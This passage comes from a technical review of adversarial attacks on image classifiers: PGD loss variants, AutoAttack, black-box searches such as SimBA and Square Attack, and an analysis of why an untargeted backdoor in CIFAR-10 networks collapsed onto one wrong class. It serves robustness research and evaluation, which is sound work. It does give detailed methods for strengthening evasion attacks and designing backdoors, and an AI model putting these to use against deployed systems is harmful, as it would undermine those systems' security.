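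Variant A+ beat untargeted DLR on all 12 networks in the study, which covered four datasets and two ways of limiting the perturbation. It was slightly weaker than the targeted attack on every network, but by at most 0.7 points. An attacker can therefore avoid most of the weakness caused by committing early to one class without targeting each class in turn. On the CIFAR-100 network, this took about a sixth of the targeted attack's computing time.

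### Changing the loss halfway

Variants A and B split the run very unequally between their two losses. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, had already tested an equal split. They ran PGD for 100 steps without restarts on 25 robust networks and switched losses after 50 steps. Cross-entropy followed by either the margin loss or DLR beat each of those losses alone on every network. Alternating between the margin loss and DLR gave almost no gain, presumably because both target the highest-scoring wrong class.

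The order of the losses had a smaller effect than in the later study, but in the same direction. On 15 CIFAR-10 networks, starting with cross-entropy and ending with DLR gave a robust accuracy 0.3 to 0.9 points lower than the reverse order. Both orders beat a single loss, so the large difference between variants A and B comes mostly from how little of variant B uses DLR.

Antoniou and colleagues also tested whether it helps to start the second loss where the first one stopped. For comparison, they ran cross-entropy and the margin loss separately for 50 steps each, both from the original image, and counted a success if either worked. On one network, accuracy was 52.24% with the better single loss, 50.75% with the two separate runs and 50.29% with the continued run. About three quarters of the total drop came from trying two losses, and the rest from continuing the run. The continued run was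 better than the separate runs on all 15 networks, but never by more than half a percentage point.

The picture also began to move further per step when the loss changed, after the earlier steps had become small. Antoniou and colleagues interpret this as a wider search. The attack may have switched to a different rival class, but it could equally have taken a new route to the same one.

### Starts that differ in their logits

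The random noise used for restarts barely changes what a network outputs. If every start leaves the same rival in the lead, every run may commit to that rival. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, choose starts that differ in their logits. For each restart they draw a list of random weights $w$ between −1 and 1, one per class, and take two steps that increase

$$\sum_i w_i\, z_i$$

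For example, with weights of −0.5 for cat, −0.2 for dog and 0.9 for lorry, the steps favour lorry even though dog is the runner-up. The ordinary attack then starts from the resulting picture. The next restart uses new weights and may favour dog.

On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logits of two starting points was 6.41 with this method and 0.38 with random noise. Two ordinary PGD steps gave only 0.43, so the variety came from the random weights, not the extra steps. With 20 restarts of 20 steps each, the method reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 46.06% to 44.45%. The improvement was smaller on ImageNet (1.2 points) and MNIST (0.1 points).

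A longer version, with 20 restarts of 150 steps, reached 44.00%, slightly below the 44.03% that Gowal and colleagues had reached by combining MultiTargeted with ordinary PGD. Different starting logits were therefore as effective as fixed targets on this network, and the attack used 3,000 gradient steps per picture instead of about 180,000.

### The probability-margin attack

Xie and colleagues' loss, the highest wrong-class probability minus the true class's probability, changes its focus as the attack proceeds. Its gradient is

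$$p_y\, \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y) - p_{\max}\, \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(\max)$$

where "max" is the leading rival. One part is the ordinary untargeted attack and the other is a targeted attack on the leading rival, each weighted by the probability of the class it concerns. For the cat picture, the gradient on the logits is (−0.41, 0.39, 0.03). It raises dog about 16 times as strongly as lorry, while cross-entropy raises dog four times as strongly. Lorry's share is its probability times the difference between the probabilities of cat and dog, so it shrinks to zero as dog draws level with cat. At the boundary, the loss pushes only the leading rival.

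With the same version of PGD, this loss gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss on all 29 robust networks that Xie and colleagues tested. The complete attack runs for 100 steps. The first 25 use only one of the two probabilities, either raising the rival class's or lowering the true class's, and the rest use the difference between them.

Xie and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-100 network that Al-Najjar and Jelasity used. The two groups' figures for plain cross-entropy and DLR agree to within 0.03 points, so their other results are comparable. Alternating losses gave 39.07%, variant A+ 38.94%, the probability-margin attack 38.92% and full AutoAttack 38.79%. These results differ by fewer than 30 images in 10,000. On this network, the details of an attack seem to matter little once it combines some early exploration with a late focus on one rival class.

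A single run still misses some images. Adding targeted Auto-PGD to the probability-margin attack lowered accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points below AutoAttack's on all 29 networks, in about a quarter of the time. On the ten CIFAR-10 networks, a series of 17 attacks lowered accuracy by up to 0.99 points more than AutoAttack did, but the difference was less than 0.2 points on nine of them.

### Standard practice in 2026

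AutoAttack is still the standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) adopts it on similar grounds. Researchers usually run AutoAttack first and then, if the defence has unusual features, design an adaptive attack that exploits them. AutoAttack doesn't replace the adaptive attack. A widely used checklist from 2019, recounted in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), asks for adaptive attacks as well as a diverse set of attacks and a check that they have converged.

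Researchers sometimes shorten the test to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than the RobustBench scores, a larger gap than the one between many of the attacks compared above. Scores from the full and shortened versions are therefore not interchangeable.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to using AutoAttack as the standard because it tests a model at only one perturbation size, and rankings can change at another. On ImageNet, all ten networks they studied moved at least two places in the ranking as the limit on the change per pixel varied. AutoAttack also gives no estimate of how far its result is from the worst case, and it uses a fixed amount of computation. They propose searching for the smallest successful perturbation of each picture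 and choosing a set of attacks to fit the computation available.

Their selection procedure also tested whether targeting classes is worth the computation. It could choose random restarts or runs aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and it picked whichever improved the results most per unit of computation. When the limit applied to the largest change in any pixel, as in most of the experiments above, only 100 of 12,000 network passes went to targeted runs, and most of the rest went to restarts. When the limit applied to the perturbation's Euclidean length, 4,700 passes went to targeted runs. The procedure chose the attacks using 17 networks. On 13 other networks, the resulting sets of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 under the per-pixel limit and on 12 under the Euclidean limit.

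## Black-box search: when the attack does not settle on a class

Most of the attacks described so far use the network's gradients. An attacker who can only send pictures and read the scores the network returns has to work without them. Tariolle and Yger report that some of these black-box attacks switch between wrong classes and waste many of their queries. They call this "class drift".

The term "class drift" is confusing here because it means nearly the opposite of drifting toward one wrong class. It means that the leading wrong class keeps changing during the attack on a single image. It does not describe whether attacks on different images concentrate on the same class.

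These attacks look like a counterexample because they use the same loss as PGD or an equivalent one. Some lower the true class's probability $p_y$, and others raise the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$. Both objectives rank images in the same order, so the difference from PGD must come from how the attacks search.

### Two attacks by trial and error

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) divides score-based attacks into two groups. Some estimate the gradient from the scores of slightly altered images. Others try random changes and keep those that lower the true class's score.

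SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), introduced by Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, belongs to the second group. It tries directions from a fixed list in random order. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. The attack adds a small amount to that value and keeps the change if $p_y$ falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same amount, and if that fails too, it moves on to the next direction. Each change takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

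Guo and colleagues reasoned that the exact direction of a change hardly matters if a decision boundary is close. In their tests, this version fooled ResNet-50 on 98.6% of ImageNet pictures, but it could change a colour value by a fifth of its full range, and direction matters more when the permitted change is small.

Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, makes larger changes. It first covers the picture with vertical stripes at the limit of the allowed change (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019, *Square Attack*). It then repaints randomly placed squares, pushing each colour channel to its upper or lower limit, and keeps a square if the loss improves. The squares shrink as the run goes on. Square Attack normally uses the margin loss, but Tariolle and Yger replaced it with cross-entropy to see what happens when the loss doesn't single out a rival.

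### Why a lower probability gives little direction

The cat picture from earlier has logits of 1.0 for cat, 0.2 for dog and −1.2 for lorry. Suppose a random change lowers both the cat and dog logits by 0.3, perhaps by blurring some fur. The probability of cat falls from 0.641 to 0.625, so SimBA keeps the change. But dog's logit is still 0.8 below cat's, so the attack is no closer to the label "dog". The margin loss would not improve, so an attack using it would reject the change. An attack aimed at dog would reject it too, because dog's probability falls from 0.288 to 0.281.

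With 1,000 classes, probability lost by the true class can spread across many others at once. One accepted change may raise the probability of "dog" and the next may raise that of "lorry". Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that SimBA can't undo the earlier change, because it uses each direction only once and the directions are orthogonal.

PGD uses the same loss but follows its gradient, which gives the leading rival the most weight and covers every pixel at once. SimBA finds out about one direction at a time. If the gradient stayed constant, SimBA would choose the right sign for every colour value it tried, and after trying all $d$ of them it would have reproduced a step of the fast gradient sign method. After only $T$ of them, the cosine similarity between its change and that full step is

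$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{d}}$$

A similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so after 1,000 changes the similarity is about 0.08. The accepted changes still favour the leading rival on average, but which other classes they help depends heavily on which pixels the search happened to pick. Tariolle and Yger used small wave patterns instead of single pixels, and the same reasoning applies to those patterns.

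Square Attack's design also shows that following the gradient more closely helps. Neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients, so a square that changes them all in the same direction tends to align better with the gradient than a square of random signs. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' test on ResNet-50 with the margin loss, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with uniform squares and 153 with random signs.

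### Aiming at the leading rival

Tariolle and Yger's remedy, opportunistic target selection (OTS), starts with an ordinary untargeted attack. After a few steps, it picks the wrong class with the highest probability and aims at that class for the rest of the run, though any wrong label still counts as success. For example, if the correct class is cat and OTS picks dog, SimBA switches from checking whether the probability of cat has fallen to checking whether the probability of dog has risen.

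The attack can make the switch after a fixed number of steps or once the same class has led for several accepted changes in a row. The main experiment used the second rule. With the first, switching at steps from 5 to 500 gave statistically indistinguishable results.

The main experiment used 100 ImageNet pictures, five networks and three attacks: SimBA, Square Attack with cross-entropy, and Bandits, which estimates gradients. Each attack ran untargeted, with OTS, and with an "oracle" target, for a total of 4,500 runs. For the oracle target, Tariolle and Yger used the class that the untargeted attack had reached, and restarted the attack from the original picture. No pixel could change by more than 8 brightness levels, and SimBA and Square Attack had 10,000 steps.

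The table gives the share of pictures on which the two random-search attacks succeeded.

| Network | SimBA | SimBA with OTS | Square Attack (CE) | Square Attack (CE) with OTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 70% | 81% | 94% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% | 52% | 100% | 100% |

The large gains were all on ResNet-50. Square Attack already succeeded on every picture with the other four networks, so it could not improve on them. SimBA could have gained more on ViT-B/16, a transformer network, but its success rate rose by only six percentage points. Over all five networks, OTS raised SimBA's success rate from 67% to 75%, and the oracle target raised it to 76%.

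OTS also saved steps. If a failed run counts as using the full budget, the average for Square Attack fell from 1,076 steps to 759, mainly because failures became successes. SimBA's average fell by only 5%, from 5,426 to 5,164.

Fixing a target class does not by itself improve the attack. When Tariolle and Yger aimed at a random wrong class on ResNet-50 instead of letting the attacks switch between classes, SimBA's success rate dropped from 43% to 14% and Square Attack's from 81% to 53%. A random class is usually far down the network's ranking.

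### The useful rival is usually visible from the start

If the early steps of an attack revealed which class to aim at, skipping them should lower the success rate. Tariolle and Yger tested this on ResNet-50 by aiming at the original picture's runner-up class from the first step. SimBA succeeded on 79% of pictures this way and 80% with OTS, while Square Attack succeeded on 96% with both methods. Square Attack reached 99% when it explored for five steps first, but the difference is only three pictures out of 100.

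On ResNet-50, OTS locked onto the class ranked second for the unaltered image in every SimBA run, because a few small changes didn't alter the ranking. With Square Attack it did so in 64% of runs, since the stripes and large squares disturb the ranking more. For both attacks, the network's scores for the unaltered image were usually enough to choose a good target, and a few exploratory queries guard against the exceptions.

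These results also show that untargeted attacks tend strongly toward a class that the network ranked highly from the start, even when they drift between classes. For SimBA and Square Attack, the class that OTS locked onto matched the class that the untargeted run led to in about 35% to 75% of cases, depending on the network and the attack. On ResNet-50, SimBA's locked class was always the original runner-up, so untargeted SimBA runs led to the runner-up at least a third of the time, compared with 0.1% if they were spread evenly across classes.

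In the remaining cases, the early leader was not the final class, which shows only that the lead changed at least once. A count of the rival classes that led during each run would be better evidence of wandering.

Tariolle and Yger also compared the perturbations after 500 steps of SimBA on ResNet-50. The untargeted perturbation had an average cosine similarity of 0.17 with the oracle-targeted one, while the OTS perturbation averaged 0.87. If every run changed the image by the same amount in every direction it tried, these averages would mean that the untargeted attack chose the same sign as the oracle-targeted attack about 59% of the time, and OTS about 93%.

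Some of this gap comes from how the comparison was set up. OTS became a targeted attack after an average of seven steps, so from then on it evaluated changes by the same kind of rule as the oracle attack, often with the same target. The high similarity confirms that targeting a class redirects the search, but it doesn't show that the leading wrong class kept changing during the untargeted attack.

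### The margin loss does much the same job

Once OTS has settled on dog, it favours changes that raise dog relative to the other classes. The margin loss is similar, but it switches rivals whenever another class takes the lead. Tariolle and Yger therefore regard OTS as a substitute for the margin loss, and compared the two using Square Attack on ResNet-50 with a larger budget of 15,000 steps.

| Version of Square Attack | Success rate | Average steps |
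|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 2,601 |
| Cross-entropy with OTS | 98.0% | 1,791 |
| Cross-entropy with the oracle target | 99.0% | 1,865 |
| Margin loss | 98.7% | 1,453 |
| Margin loss with OTS | 98.7% | 1,583 |

OTS closes nearly all of the gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss, but does not improve results with the margin loss. The small differences between the top results mean little. A success rate of 98.7% is impossible with exactly 100 pictures, so the margin-loss runs probably covered a different number of pictures from the cross-entropy runs.

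An attack using the margin loss can switch to a different wrong class at every step and still does as well as an attack fixed on one class. This suggests that an attack needs a way to reject changes that lower the true class's probability without bringing any leading wrong class closer to being predicted, but doesn't need to stay with one class.

Switching between competing classes can still hurt a targeted attack, where the margin loss compares the target class with whichever other class scores highest. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this loss inefficient, especially on ImageNet, and suggested that successive changes cancel out because the highest-scoring competitor keeps switching. They instead used the target class's cross-entropy, which takes all the competing classes into account.

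Tariolle and Yger argue that the margin loss can't simply replace OTS because it requires logits, which some attacks don't use. But probabilities are enough. Each log-probability is a logit minus the same constant, so the constant cancels when one is subtracted from another:

$$\log p_j - \log p_y = z_j - z_y$$

In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) had already used this difference to attack networks that return only probabilities. SimBA could use it too, as long as the probabilities aren't rounded to zero or one. Tariolle and Yger tested the margin loss only with Square Attack, so it is still unknown whether SimBA would gain as much from changing the loss as it does from OTS.

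Class drift is therefore more a problem with a particular choice of loss than with black-box attacks in general. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes minimizing a margin as the typical approach for score-based attacks, and Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, define score-based attacks in terms of a margin. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six existing attacks, including SimBA and Square Attack, to raise the probability of the leading wrong class. The adapted attacks choose that class again at every query, whereas OTS keeps its target once chosen.

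### Where a target made no difference

Setting a target did not improve the Bandits attack. Its success rate across the five networks was 37% untargeted, 34% with OTS and 35% with the oracle target. On VGG-16, it fell from 49% to 41% with OTS. Tariolle and Yger conclude that estimating the gradient already gives the attack enough direction.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, found that successive gradients typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so an old estimate remains useful. They therefore designed Bandits to carry its gradient estimate from one step to the next. This makes the search steadier than SimBA's, but it can still switch between wrong classes. In Tariolle and Yger's experiments, the class that OTS locked onto matched the untargeted attack's class in only 5% to 21% of Bandits runs, far less often than for the other two attacks. Bandits may therefore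 switch classes more than the other two do, and its failure to benefit from a target needs another explanation.

The attack was also unusually weak in this experiment. With 5,000 steps and a limit of 8 brightness levels, it fooled ResNet-50 on only 25% of pictures. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries and nearly 13 levels, and Bandits succeeded on 98.6% of pictures. When most runs fail because the limits are too tight, a benefit from targeting is easy to miss.

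OTS didn't help on adversarially trained networks either. Tariolle and Yger attacked two of them, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, with 50 pictures each. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of pictures and Square Attack on 56% to 70%, with no significant difference between untargeted, OTS and oracle runs. On the robust ResNet-50, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or failed after the full budget for most pictures. Only nine or ten were in between, so there were few slow but feasible runs that aiming at a rival class could have saved.

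Gradient attacks on robust CIFAR-10 networks did benefit from separate runs targeting each wrong class, sometimes by only half a percentage point. This experiment could not have detected a gain that small, because with 50 pictures, each one changes the result by two points.

The main results come from one random seed, but Tariolle and Yger repeated the comparison on the ordinary ResNet-50 with five seeds, and OTS significantly improved both random-search attacks every time. A more serious limit is that all the experiments used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Tariolle and Yger expect a smaller benefit on a dataset such as CIFAR-10, where the probability lost by the true class can go to only nine others.

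## An untargeted backdoor that collapsed onto one class

A backdoor attacker usually trains the network to assign every picture with the trigger to one chosen class. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks With Imperceptible Trigger*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead wanted each triggered picture to get a random wrong label. They trained the classifier with a loss designed for this purpose, the Evasion Loss.

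The attack worked by the usual measure, its success rate. A ResNet-18 mislabelled 96.48% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures and 90.83% of triggered ImageNet pictures. This rate counts any wrong label, so it shows little about whether the labels were random.

In *CUBA*, Wu and Zhang (2025) gave a backdoored network 1,000 triggered test images from class 1, and it classified 890 of them as class 6. An even spread over the nine wrong classes would have put about 111 in each.

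This contradicts the earlier paper, which reported random wrong labels. Yinghao Wu is an author of both, so an error in reproducing the method is less likely than if outsiders had reproduced it. But Wu and Zhang were presenting a competing method, and they show the result for only one true class. They attribute the collapse to overconfidence and to networks' tendency to find shortcuts, and say the network assigned the pictures to the "nearest alternative class".

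### Scoring the spread

Wu and Zhang measure how evenly the wrong labels are spread with a dispersibility score (DS). If $H$ is the number of classes and $q_j$ is the share of successful attacks that end in class $j$, the score is

$$\mathrm{DS} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\left(q_j - \frac{1}{H}\right)^2}$$

The score is 1 when every class gets the same share, and lowest when one class gets everything. That class then differs from an even share by $1 - 1/H$, and each of the other $H - 1$ classes by $1/H$. The mean squared deviation is

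$$\frac{1}{H}\left[\left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right)^2 + \frac{H-1}{H^2}\right] = \frac{H-1}{H^2}$$

so the score can't fall below $1 - \sqrt{H-1}/H$. This floor is 0.70 for 10 classes and about 0.90 for 100, which means that a high-looking score can describe a total collapse. The table gives the score when a few classes share the errors evenly.

| Classes sharing the errors | DS with 10 classes | DS with 100 classes |
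|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The backdoored network scored 0.7325. Even a perfectly random attack on class 1 would score only 0.967, because no successful attack can end in class 1. The network was therefore about an eighth of the way from the floor to the best possible score.

The reported DS is consistent with the count. If all 1,000 labels were wrong and 890 fell in one class, DS would be between 0.735 and 0.737, depending on how the other 110 were distributed. The reported value is slightly lower, which makes sense if about ten pictures kept their correct label, because DS leaves out failed attacks.

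Pooling several true classes can hide a collapse. Suppose the model labeled every car a truck, every truck a car, every cat a dog and so on, with each class receiving the pictures of exactly one other. Each true class would score 0.70 on its own, but all the pictures together would score 1. The 0.7325 is for a single true class, so it doesn't have this problem.

### Why the loss allows a collapse

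Wu and Zhang describe the earlier method as a modified cross-entropy that pushes triggered pictures away from their true class. The simplest loss of this kind is cross-entropy with its sign reversed:

$$L = -\mathrm{CE} = \log p_y$$

Training lowers $L$, which lowers the true class's probability. As in an attack on a single picture, any split of the remaining probability among the wrong classes gives the same loss.

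The loss also doesn't reward random labelling, because it is a sum with one term per picture, and no term compares the labels of different pictures. A network that labels 1,000 cars as frogs has the same loss as one that spreads them over nine wrong classes, provided the probability of car is equally low in both.

This freedom can't explain the collapse by itself. There are $9^{1000}$ ways to assign each of 1,000 pictures one of nine wrong labels, and nearly all of them put roughly 111 pictures in each class. If training picked one at random, 890 pictures would practically never land in the same class, so something in the training must make lopsided results more likely.

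### Why one class wins

The gradient is one cause of the collapse. As in a cross-entropy attack, each step raises the wrong classes' logits in proportion to their probabilities. Since all the triggered pictures share one set of weights, their gradients add up.

Suppose the network responds to the trigger by adding a fixed amount $u_j$ to the logit of class $j$, the same for every picture. One training step on $N$ pictures then changes that amount by

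$$\Delta u_j \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(p_j(x_n) - Y_j(x_n)\right)$$

If all the pictures have the same true class, each wrong class rises by its average probability over the set. The class with the highest average rises the most, even on pictures where a different wrong class ranks second.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cat pictures, 60 have logits of 1.0, 0.2 and −1.2 for cat, dog and lorry, and the other 40 have the dog and lorry values swapped. Attacks that raised each picture's logits separately would result in 60 pictures labelled dog and 40 labelled lorry. With a shared response, and steps that add the average gradient directly, the labels change as follows.

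| Step | Average probability of cat | Label of the 60 pictures | Label of the 40 pictures | Dog's gain minus lorry's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | cat | cat | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | dog | lorry | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.01 | dog | lorry | 0.62 |
| 8 | below 0.001 | dog | dog | 1.84 |

After two steps every picture has a wrong label, and the split between dog and lorry is still 60 to 40. As training continues, dog keeps the higher average probability, and by step 8 the pictures that had been labelled lorry are labelled dog too. Most of the collapse onto dog happens after the attack has already succeeded.

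*Gradient-Gated DPO*, the language-model paper that discusses squeezing, describes a similar late stage. Pushing down an already improbable output moves probability toward the most probable one, so the paper's method shrinks the gradient when that output's probability is extremely low.

A real network can respond differently to different pictures, especially as Xue and colleagues' triggers vary from picture to picture. Their success rates suggest that this happened. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of test pictures in its ten classes. If the network labelled every triggered picture a frog, the actual frogs would still be labelled correctly, and the success rate over all classes could not exceed 90%. ResNet-18 reached 96.48%, so its wrong labels must have included at least two classes. VGG-16 reached 89.72%, which could result from a total collapse onto one class or from many other patterns.

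### A loss without a floor

Ordinary cross-entropy can't fall below zero. As the model becomes certain of the label it is learning, the gradient fades and the logits grow ever more slowly. Negated cross-entropy has no such limit. Once the true class is improbable, the loss is approximately

$$L \approx z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$$

which is minus the margin. Widening the gap by one unit always lowers the loss by about one, however wide the gap already is.

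Suppose two classes start with equal logits, and each training step changes the logits by the full gradient. After 1,000 steps of ordinary cross-entropy training toward one class, the gap between the logits is about 7.6. After 1,000 steps of negated cross-entropy, it is about 2,000, and nothing in the loss stops it from growing further. Real training doesn't go that far, because the same weights must also classify ordinary pictures correctly and training eventually stops.

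A bounded loss helps to separate the growth of the logits from the preference for one class. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on language models, derives what happens when training lowers a probability itself instead of its logarithm. Each alternative's logit then rises in proportion to

$$p_y\, p_j$$

On each picture, the leading rival has the same advantage as before, but the whole push fades as $p_y$ approaches zero. In the example with 100 cats, the 40 pictures labelled as lorries would keep that label for thousands of steps instead of switching by step 8. Under this simple model, the missing floor keeps training going long enough for every picture to be labelled as a dog, but it doesn't create the preference for dog.

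### Does overconfidence cause the collapse?

Wu and Zhang observed that backdoored models give very high probabilities on triggered images, and they suspect that large logits are the cause. Their derivation starts from a targeted backdoor, where ordinary cross-entropy keeps raising the logit of the attacker's chosen class. This explanation relies on a chosen class, which an untargeted loss doesn't have.

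"Overconfidence" is also ambiguous here, because it depends on which labels one compares the predictions with. A targeted backdoor that assigns its chosen class a probability of 0.99 and produces that class 99% of the time is well calibrated against its own training labels but highly overconfident against the true labels. Wu and Zhang's argument concerns the size of the logits, whichever labels one uses to judge calibration.

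The size of the logits alone can't change a trained model's answers, as Wu and Zhang themselves show. Dividing the collapsed network's logits by 100 would make it far less confident, but it would still put the 890 pictures in class 6.

During training, large logits can act like a low temperature, giving the leading rival a larger share of the gradient. They can also change which arrangement of the logits lowers the loss most. Suppose a ten-class network's logits have a fixed norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). The network can lower the true class's logit and raise a single rival's by the same amount, or it can raise all nine rivals' logits equally.

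| Length of the logit list | True class's probability, nine rivals raised | True class's probability, one rival raised |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0047 | 0.0073 |
| 10 | 0.0000029 | 0.0000007 |

Raising all nine gives the lower loss at a length of 3, while raising one gives the lower loss at 10, with the switch at about 6. When logits are large, raising a single rival therefore works better on each picture, which is one way overconfidence can lead to commitment. But the calculation gives no reason for the rival to be the same on every picture. A thousand very confident predictions could still be spread evenly over nine classes, with a dispersibility score of 0.967.

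Evidence from class unlearning, which tries to remove one class from a trained model, also weakens the link. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) found that unlearned models assign pictures of the removed class to other classes with much lower confidence than they show for genuine members of those classes. So a network can move pictures out of their class without becoming extremely confident. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it covers confidence but not how the new labels are distributed, and because unlearning methods use various losses.

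Wu and Zhang's repair limits the logits and replaces the loss at the same time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of overconfidence either. The evidence supports at most the claim that overconfidence accompanies the collapse and may speed it up.

### Is "shortcut" an explanation?

Wu and Zhang take the term from Geirhos and colleagues. The collapse fits their definition because it satisfies the loss without producing the random labels that the attackers wanted. A network that swapped cars with trucks and cats with dogs would also fit, as would one that used only three wrong classes. The term covers all of these failures, so we can't predict from it alone that 890 pictures will end in one class.

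The star-and-moon network had ambiguous training pictures, but here the ambiguity is in the loss, which doesn't distinguish random labels from identical ones.

The term describes a mechanism if it means that one simple response to the trigger is easier to learn than many different ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for part of this in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. They added a small two-layer branch alongside a deeper CIFAR-10 network, averaged their outputs, and trained both together on data containing backdoors. Under five attacks, the small branch learned the backdoor faster than the deep network in the early epochs but classified clean images less accurately.

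They also examined how each branch represented the pictures after one pass through the data under the BadNets attack. Most triggered pictures formed a tight cluster in the small branch but were more scattered in the deep branch, often near their true classes. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the triggered pictures sharing a similar pattern, which a few neurons can link to a label.

That supports the shared response assumed in the example with 100 cats. However, the attacks that Zhu and colleagues studied gave all triggered pictures the same label, so the training data required a single response. It is an open question whether a network also tends to learn a single response in the untargeted case, where many would satisfy the loss. If it does, "shortcut" describes a real cause of the collapse.

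### Is class 6 the nearest class?

Wu and Zhang don't name the dataset behind the 1,000 pictures, but they compare the score with the floor for ten classes, and the only ten-class datasets they used are CIFAR-10 and MNIST. CIFAR-10 is much more likely, because it has exactly 1,000 test pictures in each class, while MNIST has 1,135 of the digit 1. Xue and colleagues also reported results for CIFAR-10 but not for MNIST.

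In the usual numbering, which starts from zero, class 1 is car, class 6 is frog and class 9 is truck, so the network would have misclassified cars as frogs. Some researchers count from one, which would make class 1 plane and class 6 dog. Neither pair is an obvious one to confuse. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked robust networks, the networks mostly confused cars and trucks with each other, and likewise planes and ships.

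In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) ran a test that shows what "nearest" would mean for cars. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without any cars and then showed it cars. A simple classifier, fitted to separate trucks from other pictures using only the truck logit, classified 90.10% of the cars as trucks. One class can thus resemble another strongly enough to concentrate its errors there, even without a backdoor or a loss that pushes pictures away from their label, but for cars that other class is truck.

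The same test gave a very different result for gradient ascent, an unlearning method that reverses the usual training updates on the pictures to be forgotten. With cross-entropy, this means training on the negated loss. After gradient ascent, only 17.14% of cars passed as trucks. Averaged over all ten classes, 28.15% of pictures passed as the most similar class, compared with 95.27% for models trained without the class. The test uses logits, not final labels, so some cars may have been labeled "truck" without passing it. Still, these results are evidence that pushing pictures away from their class doesn't automatically make the network treat them as the most similar one.

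"Nearest" could instead mean the class with the highest logit once the trigger is present, or the one whose decision boundary is closest. Frog might be nearest to car in either sense, but Wu and Zhang report measuring neither. Calling frog the nearest class because the images ended up classified as frog would be circular.

Frog could also be a default that the network falls back on when a picture is disturbed. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, which cut a ResNet-56's average accuracy from 93.7% to 41.6%. Accuracy stayed much higher on class 7 than on the rest, and the network misclassified many pictures from other classes as class 7. That class is frog, since the paper numbers classes from one, with cat as 4 and dog as 6.

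No attacker had tampered with that network, and random noise is not a trained trigger, so the match may be a coincidence. But a default class would explain a change from car to frog better than similarity does, and universal perturbations show that ordinary networks can have dominant wrong labels.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest test is to publish the wrong labels for all ten true classes and repeat the training from several random starts, because the explanations predict different results.

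| Explanation | Other true classes | New random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar class | Each goes to its own partner, such as cat to dog | The pairs stay the same |
| Default class | Most go to the same class | The class stays the same, and noise favours it too |
| Small early lead that grows | Most go to the same class | The class may change |

A default class and a growing lead could work together, with noise-like disturbance giving frog an early advantage that the gradient then increases. Researchers could check this by recording every class's average probability on the triggered pictures throughout training. If frog leads before most labels have changed, the later collapse follows from the gradient. If another class leads for a long time before frog overtakes it, the simple model of a growing lead is wrong.

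An experiment could test the role of overconfidence by fixing the norm of the logit vector at several different values and leaving the rest of the loss unchanged. If the collapse persists even when the logits are small, overconfidence isn't necessary for it. Comparing $\log p_y$ with $p_y$ as the loss would test whether it matters that $\log p_y$ is unbounded. If it does, using $p_y$ should leave the wrong labels more varied at the same success rate.

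To test the shortcut explanation, we need to measure how the trigger changes the logits for each test picture, by subtracting the logits without the trigger from the logits with it. If the differences are nearly the same for cars, cats and ships, the network has learned one response for all of them. If the differences vary widely and the network still classifies the pictures as frogs, a single simple response can't explain the collapse.

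## Training losses that spread the errors over many classes

The loss that led to the collapse rewarded every wrong label equally. Two other designs build the desired spread of labels into the training objective. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) presents the earlier one, which is for owners of public datasets who want to show that someone trained a model on their data. The owner marks some of the pictures before release, and a model trained on them tends to misclassify marked pictures.

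A targeted backdoor such as BadNets would also work as a watermark, but anyone who discovered the mark could make the model output the target class. Li and colleagues therefore wanted errors that nobody could control. The owner doesn't need to know which wrong label will appear, because the test compares the true class's probability with and without the mark.

### Random labels

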